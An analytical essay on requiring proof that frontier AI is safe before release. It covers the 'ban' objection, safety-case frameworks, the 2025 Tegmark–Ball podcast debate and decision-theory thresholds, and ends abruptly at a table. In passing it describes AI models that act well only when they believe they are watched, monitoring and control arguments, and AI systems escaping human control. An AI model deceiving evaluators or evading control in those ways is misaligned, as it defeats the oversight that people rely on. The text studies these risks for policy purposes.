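# Irreversible harm and unequal stakes as a defence of requiring proof that AI is safe before release

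## The charge that a safety proof is a ban, and the reply

A safety proof requirement bars a company from training or releasing an artificial intelligence (AI) system until the company has shown that the risk is acceptably low. Such proposals cover frontier models, the most capable general-purpose systems of the day, and respond to dangers ranging from AI-assisted biological weapons to systems that escape human control. The opposite arrangement lets a developer go ahead unless a regulator can show that the system is dangerous.

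Critics say that no developer can currently prove that its most advanced systems are safe, so requiring proof before release would act as a ban. Some supporters deny this "ban charge". Others make the "irreversibility reply" that a halt would be justified anyway, because a mistake with such a system could be catastrophic and impossible to undo.

### Who owes the evidence, and what happens without it

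The burden of proof settles who must produce the evidence, and so who loses when the evidence is missing. The default is whether the activity goes ahead or waits in the meantime. *The Burden of Proof and Arguments from Ignorance*, an open textbook chapter from CAUL OER Collective, gives the example of a pesticide maker who insists that NoMoreBugs will stay on sale because nobody has evidence against it. Suppose nobody has studied the chemical. Whether the spray is sold then depends only on who carries the burden. If the objector does, it stays on sale, but if the maker does, it is kept off sale until there is evidence that it is safe.

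Philosophers disagree about how often anyone is entitled to a rule that makes one side prove its claim or lose by default. *Putting the Burden of Proof in Its Place* (2008), a paper in the *Southern Journal of Philosophy*, opposes the common assumption that every dispute has such a rule. It argues that everyone in an ordinary argument owes reasons, and that lopsided burdens belong in special settings such as law and formal debate, which do not aim directly at the truth. Licensing is one of these settings, because an official has to permit or refuse even when the science is unsettled. A refusal under a safety proof requirement therefore means that the developer's evidence fell short, not that the system is dangerous.

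By 2024 the idea that developers should supply the evidence had reached official documents. *Proof of Claims and Trustworthiness* (2024), part of a report by the US telecommunications agency NTIA, holds AI companies "responsible for proving that those systems perform as claimed". This places the burden of proof on companies but doesn't settle whether they may release a system before meeting it, which is the issue in the charge that a safety proof is a ban.

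### An exchange on a forum in 2023

The charge and an early answer to it appear together in a short online discussion. Akash posted *Reframing the burden of proof* (2023) on 25 April 2023 on two forums where people discuss AI risk. Akash objected that people who test AI models for dangerous abilities tended to presume a model safe if they found nothing. Akash had heard colleagues say that companies should be free to deploy a model so long as one outside group of evaluators could find nothing wrong with it.

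Akash gave three reasons for moving the burden of proof to the companies. The possible loss, "the complete and permanent destruction or disempowerment of humanity", far exceeds the possible gain of getting safe AI a few years or decades sooner. Testers may never learn to detect every danger, particularly if a model has reasons to hide what it can do. And companies have more money, expertise and access than any outside auditor. Akash based the approach on drug approval, in which the company does the research, reports the risks and waits for the government to review the evidence.

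One reader answered that anybody who thinks AI development should be banned ought to say so. Akash asked what in the proposal amounted to a ban, and said that making developers show safety beyond a reasonable doubt seemed quite different from banning development. The reader replied that the most obvious reading of such a rule is "all AI development is banned", since nobody seems to know what a proof of safety would look like. The rule would make sense, the reader wrote, if people already knew that some types of model were safe and wanted to hold developers to those types. The reader asked whether any existing system would pass, and argued that the rule would stop everything if officials enforced it as written. If they relaxed it, developers might file a six-thousand-page "proof" that only large firms could afford to prepare, or prove something narrow, such as that a model never prints a racial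 slur. The thread ended without anyone naming a system that would pass.

Akash was right that the two rules differ in form. A safety proof requirement is a ban that ends when a stated condition is met, while an ordinary ban has no such condition. The difference means little in practice until someone can meet the condition, and a footnote to the post acknowledged that there were no concrete answers yet about what evidence would be enough. The reader's other worry, about a relaxed rule, deserves as much attention. Officials can always make the condition easy enough to meet, but it might then have nothing to do with catastrophic risk.

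Other readers favoured very different versions of the rule. One preferred "burden of evidence" and expected that, in practice, a company would report that it had spent a certain amount on red teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave) and had found no problems. This nearly restores the habit Akash was attacking, with the company in place of the outside tester. Greg Colbourn, commenting on the other forum, wanted the company to prove "100% perfect, 0 failure modes" alignment for any model that could scale to superintelligence, an AI system that greatly outperforms all humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. He would have put any small remaining risk to a global vote.

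The ban charge is unanswerable against Colbourn's version. Jeremy Howard's *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023) argues that nobody can ensure that a general-purpose device, whether a computer or a pen, will never be used for harm. The only way to rule out misuse of an AI model is therefore to let nobody use it directly. Howard's premise is correct, and it defeats any rule that demands a guarantee, but it does not by itself defeat a rule that limits the probability of harm.

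### Affirmative safety and safety cases

*Affirmative safety* (Wasil, Clymer and colleagues, 2024) proposes a limited rule. Regulators would list categories of large-scale risk and set an acceptable level for each, and a developer would have to show that its activities stay below all of them. The paper's illustrative figures are 1 in 100,000 for AI-enabled biological weapons, for major cyberattacks and for widespread loss of control over AI systems, 1 in 10,000 for misinformation that gravely threatens democratic institutions, and 1 in 1,000 for an unexpected economic shock. The table gives no period for these figures. A regulator would have to add one, because 1 in 100,000 per year and 1 in 100,000 per model are different limits.

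The developer would present behavioural evidence about what the model does across many inputs, cognitive evidence about its internal workings, and developmental evidence about how it was built and trained. Wasil and colleagues add operational evidence, such as information security, safety culture and the capacity to respond to an emergency.

One of their proposed tests shows how demanding the cognitive part is. Researchers prepare two models that give identical outputs on a chosen set of inputs. One follows the developer's instructions, and the other does so only when it infers that it is being watched. The developer has to tell them apart from their internals alone. Harder versions use a hundred models, an unknown number of them deceptive. In 2024, Wasil and colleagues wrote that they knew of no result from mechanistic interpretability, the study of a network's internal computations, that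 could meaningfully strengthen an argument for safety, and of few formal guarantees for frontier systems.

Testing a model's outputs would not be enough to fill the gap. By a standard rule of statistics, a tester who sees no failures needs about 3,000 independent trials to be 95% confident that the failure rate is under 1 in 1,000, and about 300,000 trials for 1 in 100,000. The trials also have to resemble real use, and their results are misleading if the model behaves well only when it recognises a test. The limits also concern events such as a biological attack, which no laboratory can run thousands of times, so the developer has to argue from substitute tests.

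A developer would make that argument in a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Six British industries use the method, and *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) adapts it to AI. The developer first describes the whole deployment, including the human reviewers and the monitoring software. It then names the outcomes it must prevent, justifies its assumptions about the setting, and breaks the deployment into parts. Finally, it estimates the risk from each part alone and from the parts acting together. The case succeeds if the chance of catastrophe during the deployment period falls below a limit, for example 0.1%. Clymer and colleagues also want reviewers to study an opposing "risk case", and auditors to withdraw approval if new evidence undermines the argument.

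That sample limit is a hundred times looser than the one for loss of control in *Affirmative safety*, although Joshua Clymer and David Krueger worked on both papers. Both numbers are placeholders, and the papers define the harms somewhat differently. Still, the gap suggests there was little agreement on what would end the ban. The essay *Systems that cannot be unsafe cannot be safe* goes further and holds that without an agreed standard nobody is entitled to call a model even "partly safe".

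Clymer and colleagues sort the possible arguments into four kinds, and the sorting does more for the debate than any of the numbers.

- **Inability:** the system could not cause a catastrophe in any realistic setting. Testers devise tasks that stand in for the dangerous ones, train the system to attempt them, and record that it still fails.
- **Control:** the system might be capable of a catastrophe, but restrictions and monitoring prevent one.
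- **Trustworthiness:** the system could cause a catastrophe and will not, because it behaves as intended even in unfamiliar conditions.
- **Deference:** AI advisers that have earned trust vouch for the system.

They expect developers to move down this list as systems grow more powerful. A weak model can pass because it is unable to cause the harm, so a safety proof requirement with a stated limit would not stop all AI development, as the forum reader feared it would. But when Clymer and colleagues rated sixteen example arguments for practicality, strength and usefulness with very powerful systems, none got full marks on all three. The charge that the requirement is a ban is therefore strongest for the most capable systems, which are the systems its supporters worry about most.

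### The irreversibility reply, premise by premise

A supporter can concede all of that and still defend the rule. Set out in steps, the irreversibility reply runs as follows.

1. *The possible harm is catastrophic.* With AI the feared outcomes extend to human extinction. The halts and bills of 2026 supply the most recent evidence from AI itself.
2. *Nobody could undo it.* Irreversible harm is harm after which the earlier state cannot be restored and the mistake cannot be corrected. The closest comparison is mirror life, hypothetical bacteria built from mirror-image versions of natural molecules, which people might never be able to recall from the environment.
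3. *Wrongly allowing the activity costs far more than wrongly blocking it.* This is what asymmetric stakes means. Calculations with explicit probabilities test the premise, and drug approval is the awkward case for it, because patients can die while a good medicine waits.
4. *So the default should be to wait.* Reactor licensing works on this default, and the disputes over gain-of-function research, in which scientists give a pathogen new abilities, show governments struggling to apply it.
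5. *This holds even if the wait is long.* The physicist Max Tegmark and the policy analyst Dean Ball argued about this in 2025, and nuclear weapons are the case in which governments did not wait.

Akash's first reason already contains most of this, including the remark that the delay might last decades, but it doesn't include an estimate of how likely the harm is. A terrible but nearly impossible outcome does not obviously outweigh a large and likely benefit, so the argument for waiting needs that estimate, along with some estimate of what would be lost by waiting.

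Critics mostly attack the premise that wrongly blocking a safe system does little harm. Howard argued that irreversibility is a reason for legislators to be careful too, because the effects of AI regulation "may turn out to be impossible to undo". If the public may use models only through a narrow service, he reasoned, people inside the companies keep full access, and they gain an enormous advantage over everyone else if AI becomes very powerful. One of Akash's readers worried that strict rules would hold back a responsible developer and let a less responsible one get ahead. Other opponents of a pause say that it would confine safety researchers to weaker models and make a sudden jump in capability more likely later. If any of this is right, blocking can also cause irreversible harm, and defenders of the proof requirement have to compare the two harms.

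Another objection is that demanding proof of safety for every past invention would have prevented a great deal of useful work, and that most safety rules came after people had seen the harm. Defenders answer that very few technologies have carried a credible threat to humanity that people recognised in advance, among them nuclear weapons and some research on biological weapons. This is a fair answer, but it means that somebody must first show that AI is one of those technologies. One way to divide the work is for critics to establish that a class of systems could be catastrophic, after which each developer must show that its own system is not. People who reject the critics' case would then have no reason to accept the demand on developers.

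### Stopping a release, a training run or a field

"Ban" covers three different stops, and the charge has different force against each.

A release rule applies to a system that already exists, so the developer can test it, examine its internals, try out restrictions and come back with a better case. If approval never comes, the developer still has the model, so wrongly blocking a system does the least harm at this stage. The comparison with ordinary products also fits best here, though Korzekwa (2023), in *Product safety is a poor model for AI governance*, complained that many policy proposals ignore the realities of "safely creating powerful AI". But a company can use a powerful system without selling it. Clymer and colleagues count internal use as deployment, including automating machine-learning research with AI, and a release rule that covers only public launches would miss it.

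Before a training run there is no model to test, so the developer has to predict the model's properties from smaller models, the training method or a formal guarantee about the design. The ban charge has much more force at this stage because behavioural evidence, the easiest kind to collect, is unavailable. Wasil and colleagues nevertheless want their rule to cover development as well as deployment. Akash acknowledged that a full regime would probably examine training runs in advance, but left the matter out of the post. A middle course is to split the run into stages and require a new safety case before each. Clymer and colleagues say that their framework could be adapted to decisions about whether to continue training. At those points the developer would at least have a partly trained model to study.

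Stopping a whole field is a different demand again. *Pausing AI Developments Isn’t Enough. We Need to Shut it All Down* argues that people who cannot tell whether they are creating a self-aware system do not know what they are doing and should stop. The essay also expresses doubt that six months would be enough to close the gap. This demand is openly a ban. Requiring a safety proof for every frontier training run in every country would have much the same effect for as long as no developer could pass. However, work on weaker systems could continue, and the first developer with an adequate safety case could resume frontier training without waiting for the others.

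## The Tegmark–Ball debate of 2025

In late 2025, Max Tegmark and Dean Ball debated on Liron Shapira's podcast Doom Debates for more than an hour and a half about whether governments should ban superintelligence until somebody can show that it is safe. Tegmark is an AI researcher at MIT and president of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on extreme risks from technology. Ball had recently left the White House, where he was the main staff writer of the Trump administration's AI Action Plan. Shapira's transcript, *Max Tegmark vs. Dean Ball*, contains nearly all of the defence based on irreversible harm, along with its two best-known comparisons, gain-of-function research and hydrogen bombs.

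### The statement

The argument began with the *Statement on Superintelligence*, which Tegmark's Future of Life Institute had released in October 2025. It calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, to last until scientists broadly agree that the work will be safe and controllable and the public strongly supports it. More than 71,000 people have signed it, including the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, the broadcaster Steve Bannon, and Mike Mullen, a former chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff.

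This is a conditional ban, and its condition is harder to meet than a requirement to prove safety. A developer could present an excellent safety case and still have to wait because scientists remained divided or the public disliked the project. Stuart Russell, another AI researcher who signed, described the proposal as "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense" in the institute's announcement, Hardin's *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (2026). His description is generous, since the text asks for a prohibition.

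The announcement also reports the poll that seems to be the source of Tegmark's claim, repeated in the debate, that 95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence. Only 5% of respondents supported the current unregulated development, so the 95% appears to be everyone else. The 64% who wanted no superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable is a better measure of support for the statement.

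Ball had attacked the statement online before the debate. *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, a post by the blogger Zvi, collects the exchange. Ball wrote that he would have stayed silent if the signatories had simply said that nobody should ever build superintelligence. He objected to the words "until proven safe" because he could not see how existing research would continue under that condition. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who signed, was surprised, because he had imagined that the drafters added the condition as a concession to people like Ball. Tegmark answered that people rightly wanted to ban child labour before they had defined "child" or "labour". Ball replied that child labour rules are far easier to put into practice, and offered to discuss the matter live.

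### An "FDA for AI" with graded classes

Ball opened the debate by arguing that a statute banning superintelligence would have to define it, and that any workable definition would also cover systems people ought to have. As an example, he described a system that has solved the outstanding problems of mathematics, writes code and reasons about law better than any human, and speeds up AI research. He expected such a system by roughly 2030 and did not think it had to be dangerous. He predicted that in practice officials would allow GPT-6 and then ban GPT-7 as too scary. He also argued that nobody can study the safety of such a system without building much of it, so he expected a specially approved group to end up with a monopoly.

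Tegmark replied that the law did not need to define superintelligence. Legislators would list the harms that society will not accept, such as teaching terrorists to make biological weapons or overthrowing the US government, and a company would have to show an "FDA for AI" that its system would not cause them. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides which medicines companies may sell in the United States. Under Tegmark's proposal, the company would measure its system's benefits and harms, and independent experts with no financial stake would decide whether the system was good for the public overall. Ball remarked that this was a licensing regime rather than a ban, and Tegmark agreed that he had taken the idea from the way governments treat other technologies.

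In the fuller transcript, The Cognitive Revolution's *Superintelligence*, Tegmark pointed out that regulators ask much more of a new opioid than of a new cough medicine. He wanted AI systems sorted in the same way into four classes, with stricter standards for more dangerous systems. Translation software would face very easy requirements, since the worst likely result is embarrassment, while a leading system for designing proteins or DNA would face close scrutiny. Tegmark predicted a golden age of medical treatments and self-driving cars under these rules, but said that for superintelligence itself "nobody would be able to make a safety case yet". He said that waiting 20 years to do it properly would be "just fine".

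Tegmark thus accepted the charge that he was proposing a ban for the top class, but rejected it for every class below. His position was also narrower than the statement because it dropped the requirement for public buy-in, replaced broad scientific consensus with a panel's judgement, and took benefits into account. Ball noted in closing that Tegmark had spent little time defending the statement.

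Tegmark was less clear about when a company would need approval. He complained that a company could legally release superintelligence tomorrow, but he also said that nobody should be allowed to build it before anyone can control it. He cited nuclear reactors, whose owners need permission before construction starts. The objection that such a rule amounts to a ban is much stronger if the rule covers building than if it covers only release.

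Even if a law lists harms instead of defining superintelligence, somebody must still decide what counts as a new product and which class it belongs to. In *An FDA for AI?* (2024), Carpenter and Ezell examined approval regulation, in which a government licence depends on experiments that the developer must run. They argued that a simple version would fit frontier AI badly, partly because the product is hard to define, the harms are deeply uncertain, and the risks may spread from one system or place to another. Nathan Labenz, who had signed the statement and republished the debate on his podcast, said that he might reluctantly accept an FDA-like regulator if nothing better were on offer.

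### When one mistake is too many

Ball described what he called the traditional American way of regulating. People build a technology and gain experience with it, courts deal with the harms, and the lessons gradually become standards and then law. Tegmark agreed that this had worked well. Carmakers sold cars, people died, and governments then required seat belts, traffic lights and speed limits. Fire codes and fire engines also came long after people began using fire.

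Tegmark objected that science keeps making technology more powerful, and that at some level of power, learning from mistakes stops being a good strategy because a single mistake does more damage than a society can accept. He placed hydrogen bombs above that level and said nobody would let supermarkets sell them and wait for a nuclear winter before writing the rules. He also said he could not start plutonium research in his own laboratory even if he promised to be careful, because society considers even one mistake there unacceptable and knows he could not compensate for the damage.

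Tegmark put superintelligence further above the threshold than nuclear weapons. By the calculations he cited, the worst nuclear war with Russia would kill about 99% of Americans but leave some 3 million alive. If people lost control of machines that could do every job better than they could, including building more machines, he argued, nobody would be able to correct the error. He put protein-folding software and self-driving cars below the threshold and was content to leave them to liability and gradual regulation.

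Ball had answered an earlier question by appealing to liability, under which a company that releases a system recklessly or with gross negligence can be sued for the resulting harm. Tegmark asked, "Who do they pay if we're all extinct?" He made the same point about a smaller disaster, using the example of gain-of-function research. Whether such research caused COVID-19 is disputed, but if it did, relatives of the dead could sue the scientists and their university, and neither would have nearly enough money to compensate them. Tegmark said this was why the US government had restricted the research, and why scientists need special laboratories and prior approval even for work that seems less frightening. He called the attempt to build AI systems that improve AI systems "digital gain-of-function research" and asked why only the biological kind should face binding rules.

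The liability argument applies to any harm that exceeds what the responsible company owns, not only to extinction. A legislature could also respond to such harms with compulsory insurance or fixed safety duties, without requiring proof before release. The hydrogen bomb example supports a different conclusion from the one Tegmark drew in the debate. Because the law forbids private buyers to have a bomb, whatever safety case they might offer, the example fits the prohibition in the statement better than it fits an FDA for AI. Biosafety rules, with their graded laboratories, fit the FDA version. In both cases, everyone agrees on how the harm would happen, and Ball denied that this was true of superintelligence.

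### What Ball granted and what he disputed

Ball agreed that liability has limits. He said that if a model helped somebody start a pandemic that caused a hundred trillion dollars in damage, the lawsuits would bankrupt OpenAI and still not fully compensate the victims. He called tail risks, meaning improbable but enormous harms, a classic case for public policy that goes beyond liability.

Ball wanted evidence that a particular risk was real, and he said such evidence had changed his mind before. In 2024 he opposed SB 1047, a California bill on extreme cyber and biological harms from AI models, because he doubted that larger models would acquire the dangerous skills. Then OpenAI released o1, a model that reasons step by step before it answers, and performance in biology and hacking rose sharply. Ball could now see how a model that reasons about biology and operates scientific software could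 lead to a virus made in a laboratory, and in 2025 he supported SB 53, a narrower successor to the bill. He saw no comparable path to human extinction. He said that if Tegmark's side could turn its fear into a test with an agreed pass mark, the companies would probably run it without a law.

Tegmark answered with the example of thalidomide, a drug for morning sickness that caused babies to be born without arms or legs. He put the toll at over 100,000 American babies, which is far too high. The worldwide figure was around 10,000, and the United States had not approved the drug. Its makers could not have predicted the injury, and nobody understood the mechanism. A sensible regulator would still have tried the drug on a few people before millions took it. Tegmark said the aim was to shift the burden of proof from politicians, who would otherwise have to explain exactly why something is dangerous,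 to the company, which can do the research.

Tegmark and Ball disagreed about the burden of proof. Ball thought that a critic must describe a credible mechanism of harm before the state may demand proof of safety, while Tegmark thought that not knowing the mechanism was a reason to demand such proof. The thalidomide example only partly supports Tegmark's position, because drug regulators know from experience that chemicals can cause birth defects and can look for them. There is no comparable record of human extinctions and, as Tegmark remarked, there could not be one.

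Instead of models, Ball would regulate the physical choke points between a dangerous idea and a dangerous object. A model is information, which is very hard to control, and he compared it to a computer or software, which governments do not license even though people have died because of both. His choke points included high-security laboratories and screening, in which companies that manufacture DNA to order check whether a customer is trying to make a pathogen. Ball had worked on screening policy in the White House, and he said that AI made it more urgent. His proposal is a good answer to the bioweapon on Tegmark's list, but his examples were all biological, and he offered no equivalent for a system that escapes its operators.

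Ball thought such an escape unlikely. He argued that every general-purpose technology has improved itself without the process running out of control, as when people used iron to make better iron and computers to design better computers. Tegmark replied that people had always been part of the loop and had set its pace. He gave a nuclear explosion as an example of a self-multiplying process without people in the loop. He said machines that think a hundred times faster than people and copy one another's knowledge instantly might make more progress in a month than humanity had made in a thousand years.

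When pressed on timing, Ball said he expected general safety standards for AI models to emerge over the next decade or longer, and conceded that superintelligence might arrive first. On Tegmark's premises, that possibility is enough to rule out the gradual approach. Ball accepted it because he thought the catastrophe very unlikely.

### Ball's case against licensing

Ball's other objections concern what a licensing agency would do once it existed, and they would matter even to someone who shared Tegmark's fears.

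One difficulty was what evidence an applicant would have to supply. Ball said that aviation regulators ask a manufacturer for positive statements about a plane's parts, for instance that the metal in a turbine meets a given standard, rather than proof that the plane will never crash. He could not see what the equivalent statements would be for a system that does almost everything. Tegmark thought that the government should ask only for the overall result, such as the average number of flight hours before a failure, and let each company decide how to achieve it. For weaker models, Clymer and colleagues' inability argument would supply some positive statements.

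Ball also feared that the agency's remit would expand. He argued that successful AI will threaten many established businesses and professions, which would use the approval process to block it. He imagined a law requiring the Supreme Court to vote in public on whether each new model is likely to take over the world. He would oppose the law but would not worry about the results, because he expected the justices to clear every model unanimously. But if a panel of union representatives and other interested parties made the decision, and was asked about lost jobs and vaguer dangers, he thought it might block a version of GPT-7 that would do a great deal of good.

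Tegmark agreed that things like this get political. He said he would be happy to begin with one light requirement, a good quantitative case that the system will not overthrow the government. This sounds almost the same as Ball's imaginary vote, but the default is different. Ball's judges would let a model through unless they thought a takeover likely, even if nobody understood the model. Tegmark's regulator would hold it back until the company had shown that the risk was small.

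Ball's main criticism of the FDA was that it had written into law an old assumption that a disease takes the same form in everyone. The agency judges drugs by their average results in large populations, but many diseases, including cancer, turned out to vary from patient to patient and need personal treatments. By the time this was understood, an industry of clinical trials had grown up around the old method, and its members had reasons to defend it. Since nobody yet knows what advanced AI will look like, Ball expected an AI regulator to make the same kind of mistake, perhaps harming safety as well as innovation. He didn't want to abolish drug testing, and when Tegmark pressed him on why AI should be treated differently, he returned to the drawbacks of a new regime and the success of lightly regulated computers and software.

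Ball feared tyranny most. He described a state run by a few people who control the decisive technology, with a protected class living off legal privileges and a large underclass with little power over its own life. He thought this outcome was "very likely" and that licensing would make it likelier. He added that the United States would hurt itself by slowing down while others did not. Tegmark distinguished between two races with China. He said the countries could compete to build controllable tools, but he called a competition to release uncontrollable superintelligence a "suicide race", which he thought the Chinese leadership would forbid for its own sake.

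### Two estimates of doom

Shapira asked both men for their probability of doom, meaning a catastrophe on the scale of extinction, if governments added no more regulation. Ball took doom to mean AI systems seizing control of the world and killing large numbers of people, and answered "sub 1%, it's 0.01% or something like that". Tegmark put the chance that people lose control at over 90% if companies remain free to launch superintelligence and worry about lawsuits later. He cited a paper he wrote with three MIT students on a popular plan for controlling superintelligence, in which weaker systems help supervise stronger ones. The plan failed 92% of the time in their most optimistic scenario.

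Tegmark's figure is about 9,000 times Ball's, but they measure different things. Tegmark's is the chance of losing control of a superintelligence that somebody has already launched, whether or not anyone dies, while Ball's is the chance of a violent takeover. Before the debate, Ball told 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation, that the chance of something he would call superintelligence within 20 years was upwards of 80%. But he doubted that it would attack people, because he thought an AI seeking power would do better by creating wealth, as companies do, than by fighting. According to The Cognitive Revolution, he later wrote on Twitter that he had made up the 0.01% on the spot because he considered the concept unserious, so it is not a considered estimate that could be used in a calculation.

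Shapira concluded that both men's policies were "totally downstream" of these probabilities, and said they would arrive at very similar ideas if each moved to 25% or 40%. The numbers clearly matter, and Ball's change of mind after o1 shows that evidence of danger can move him towards regulation. But the probabilities alone don't determine policy. Ball's 0.01% is ten times the limit that Wasil and colleagues suggested for widespread loss of control, so someone who took it seriously could still want developers to supply more evidence. It would also be possible to put the risk at 40% and believe, for Ball's reasons, that a licensing agency would make things worse.

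### Where the two men stood in 2026

Ball had published an alternative before the debate. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) proposed that statutes on frontier AI should cover large developers as organisations, rather than particular models or their uses. Ball returned to the idea in June 2026, arguing that the Trump administration's testing programme for frontier models, officially voluntary, had become a licensing regime in practice. According to SmarterX, a business site that summarised his essay, he wanted government-certified independent auditors to check each company against its own published safety framework. Companies would then have to provide evidence of how they behave, but could release a new model without first proving it safe.

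On 6 July 2026 Ball joined OpenAI as head of strategic futures, a post that covers catastrophic risk and relations with governments. He made his later remarks as an employee of a company that a licensing law would bind, although he says that his essays are his own. Those remarks are also gloomier than anything he said to Tegmark. In September Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) described an essay in which he imagined "self-sovereign" AI agents that operate beyond human control, earn money and buy their own computing power. Exame's *'É hora de encerrar a corrida da IA', diz executivo da OpenAI* (2026) reported that he wrote the same week that human experts had lost, or would soon lose, the ability to give robust guarantees that frontier systems will not do dangerous and unpredictable things. He called it madness to race towards such an outcome and urged governments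 to coordinate internationally.

Ball still worried most about concentrated power, which he ranked in *These Parchment Barriers* as the largest and most serious long-run risk. In an October lecture covered by The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026), he asked his audience to reject the belief that machines will inevitably replace people as the force that drives society. Tegmark had ended the debate with much the same appeal, calling for a "pro-human future" in which people stay in charge. In February 2026, his institute announced a multimillion-dollar campaign for federal and state AI safety rules.

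Ball's change of tone partly tests Shapira's prediction. By September he accepted that developers cannot guarantee the safety of their most advanced systems, a factual premise shared by critics and supporters of requiring proof of safety. In the debate he had treated American restraint as too damaging while others pressed ahead, and now he wanted countries to stop racing. But the remedies that Exame reported were diplomacy and government help with alignment, interpretability, security and monitoring, and did not include requiring developers to prove a model safe before releasing it.

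## When unequal stakes justify demanding proof

Shapira thought Tegmark and Ball favoured different policies because their estimates of the chance of catastrophe were so far apart. Decision theory, the study of how to choose under uncertainty, can show how much depends on that estimate and how much on the stakes. The numbers in the examples below are illustrative unless a named author supplied them.

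### The break-even probability

Suppose a regulator has to allow or block a system that might be disastrous. Let *p* be the probability of disaster, *L* the loss from wrongly allowing a disastrous system, and *B* the loss from wrongly blocking a safe one. Allowing the system costs *pL* on average, and blocking it costs (1 − *p*)*B*. The regulator should allow it only when *pL* is smaller than (1 − *p*)*B*, which is the same as

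*p* < *B* / (*B* + *L*)

Suppose a safe system would bring benefits worth 1 a year, and a wrong refusal would delay it by 20 years, so *B* is 20. If a disaster would cause a loss of 1,000, the regulator should allow the system only when *p* is below 20/1,020, or about 2%. This threshold falls as the possible loss grows.

| Loss from a disaster (*L*) | Highest acceptable probability when *B* = 20 |
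|---|---|
| 1,000 | about 2% |
| 10,000 | about 0.2% |
| 200,000 | about 0.01% |
| 2,000,000 | about 0.001% |

Ball's improvised figure of 0.01% fails the test only if a disaster is about 10,000 times as bad as the delay. The bottom row shows the limit of 1 in 100,000 that Wasil and colleagues suggested for widespread loss of control. A regulator who adopted that limit while expecting a 20-year delay would in effect treat a disaster as if it were 100,000 times as bad as the delay.

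Unequal stakes therefore determine how low the probability of harm must be to justify release, but we still have to estimate that probability. Two people who agree on *L* and *B* can reach opposite decisions if one puts the probability at 5% and the other at 0.01%.

The starting estimate of danger also determines how much evidence a developer should have to provide. Suppose the regulator starts at 5%, or odds of 1 to 19. With *L* at 1,000, the bar is odds of 1 to 50. By Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a probability in light of evidence, the developer needs evidence about 2.6 times as likely to appear if the system is safe as if it is dangerous. With *L* at 10,000, the evidence has to be about 26 times as likely, and in the bottom row more than 5,000 times. Behavioural tests alone are unlikely to distinguish safe systems from dangerous ones that well. A regulator who started at 0.01%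 would need no evidence from the developer in the first two rows. Waiting is the right default only if the estimated danger exceeds the bar before the developer submits any evidence.

The charge that the rule amounts to a ban affects this calculation through *B*. If developers could satisfy the rule in two years, *B* would be 2, and with *L* at 1,000 the bar would be about 0.2%. If nobody could satisfy it for a century, *B* would be 100 and the bar would rise to about 9%. The longer compliance takes, the larger *L* or the more probable the disaster must be to justify a strict standard.

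### Infinite losses and tiny probabilities

Some defenders avoid estimating *p* by making *L* enormous. If extinction counts as an infinite loss, any probability of it above zero justifies blocking release, even if that probability comes from a scenario somebody has just made up.

Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025), in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, make a legal version of the argument. They rely on the precautionary principle, under which a lack of full scientific certainty is no excuse for postponing protection when delay may have irreversible consequences. They say that most experts who warn about extinction claim only that the risk is unclear and nobody can dismiss it, not that extinction is likely. They also quote the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2013 remark that even a small probability of existential catastrophe "could be highly practically significant". They conclude that the right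 to life under international law gives governments a duty to regulate AI. That duty falls short of a requirement to prove safety, because a government could also meet it with inspections, emergency powers or limits on particular uses.

Treating extinction as an infinite loss doesn't help in choosing a policy, because refusing to build superintelligence can also end in extinction, for example through a pandemic or nuclear war that an advanced system might have prevented. If both options risk an infinite loss, their expected losses can't be usefully compared. If the loss is very large but finite, its size largely cancels out and the choice depends on the two probabilities. If building carries a 2% risk of extinction, and not building carries a 0.5% risk that the system would have removed, the case for blocking is overwhelming, but it would be just as overwhelming for building if the figures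 were reversed.

*A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk* (Binder, 2021) models when to launch by comparing the one-off risk of launching with the background risk from everything else that builds up while waiting. Roughly, waiting another year is worthwhile as long as it reduces the launch risk by more than that year's background risk. Binder was surprised by how easily launch risks of a few per cent could be rational for humanity to accept, and worried that selfish actors would accept even larger ones.

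Supporters of the proof requirement can fairly reply to the complaint about tiny probabilities that they don't think the probability is tiny. *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) cites a survey of AI experts with a median estimate of existential risk of about 10%. At 10%, with *B* at 20, blocking is justified once the loss from a disaster exceeds 180, or nine times the loss from delay, so the argument doesn't need an infinite loss. Survey answers are opinions rather than measurements, but they are enough to separate this case from the made-up story. People who want a firmer filter can adopt Ball's demand for a credible mechanism, but they would then miss dangers that nobody yet understands.

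In his 2006 article *Irreversible and Catastrophic*, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein proposed two narrower alternatives to strong forms of the precautionary principle, one for catastrophic harm and one for irreversible harm. He had long criticised the strong forms because there are risks on every side, so a rule against taking risks forbids both acting and refraining. His catastrophic harm principle tells regulators to pay special attention to the worst outcomes even when they are improbable, because people tend to undervalue very large, unlikely losses and politicians put off precautions that are expensive now and bring benefits much later. Regulators must still consider the cost of the precautions. Where nobody can attach probabilities to the outcomes, Sunstein allowed some room for choosing the policy whose worst outcome is least bad. That method works well if a halt to AI would sacrifice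 only money and time, but badly for anyone who thinks a halt could itself be catastrophic.

### The value of waiting to learn

Sunstein based his principle for irreversible harm on option value, the value of keeping a choice open until more is known. The economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, and separately Claude Henry, had developed the idea in 1974. For example, owners who keep a forest this year can still clear it next year, but if they clear it now they can't restore it by then. If they will soon learn how valuable the forest is, keeping it has an extra value that an ordinary comparison of average costs and benefits leaves out.

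Suppose building a system now yields 1 immediately. Afterwards it yields another 10 with probability 0.9, or a loss of 80 with probability 0.1, and nobody can shut it down. Waiting gives up the immediate 1.

| Policy | Calculation | Average result |
|---|---|---|
| Build now | 1 + 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 80 | 2 |
| Wait, find out which case holds, build only if it is the good one | 0.9 × 10 | 9 |
| Wait, find out nothing, then build | 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 80 | 1 |

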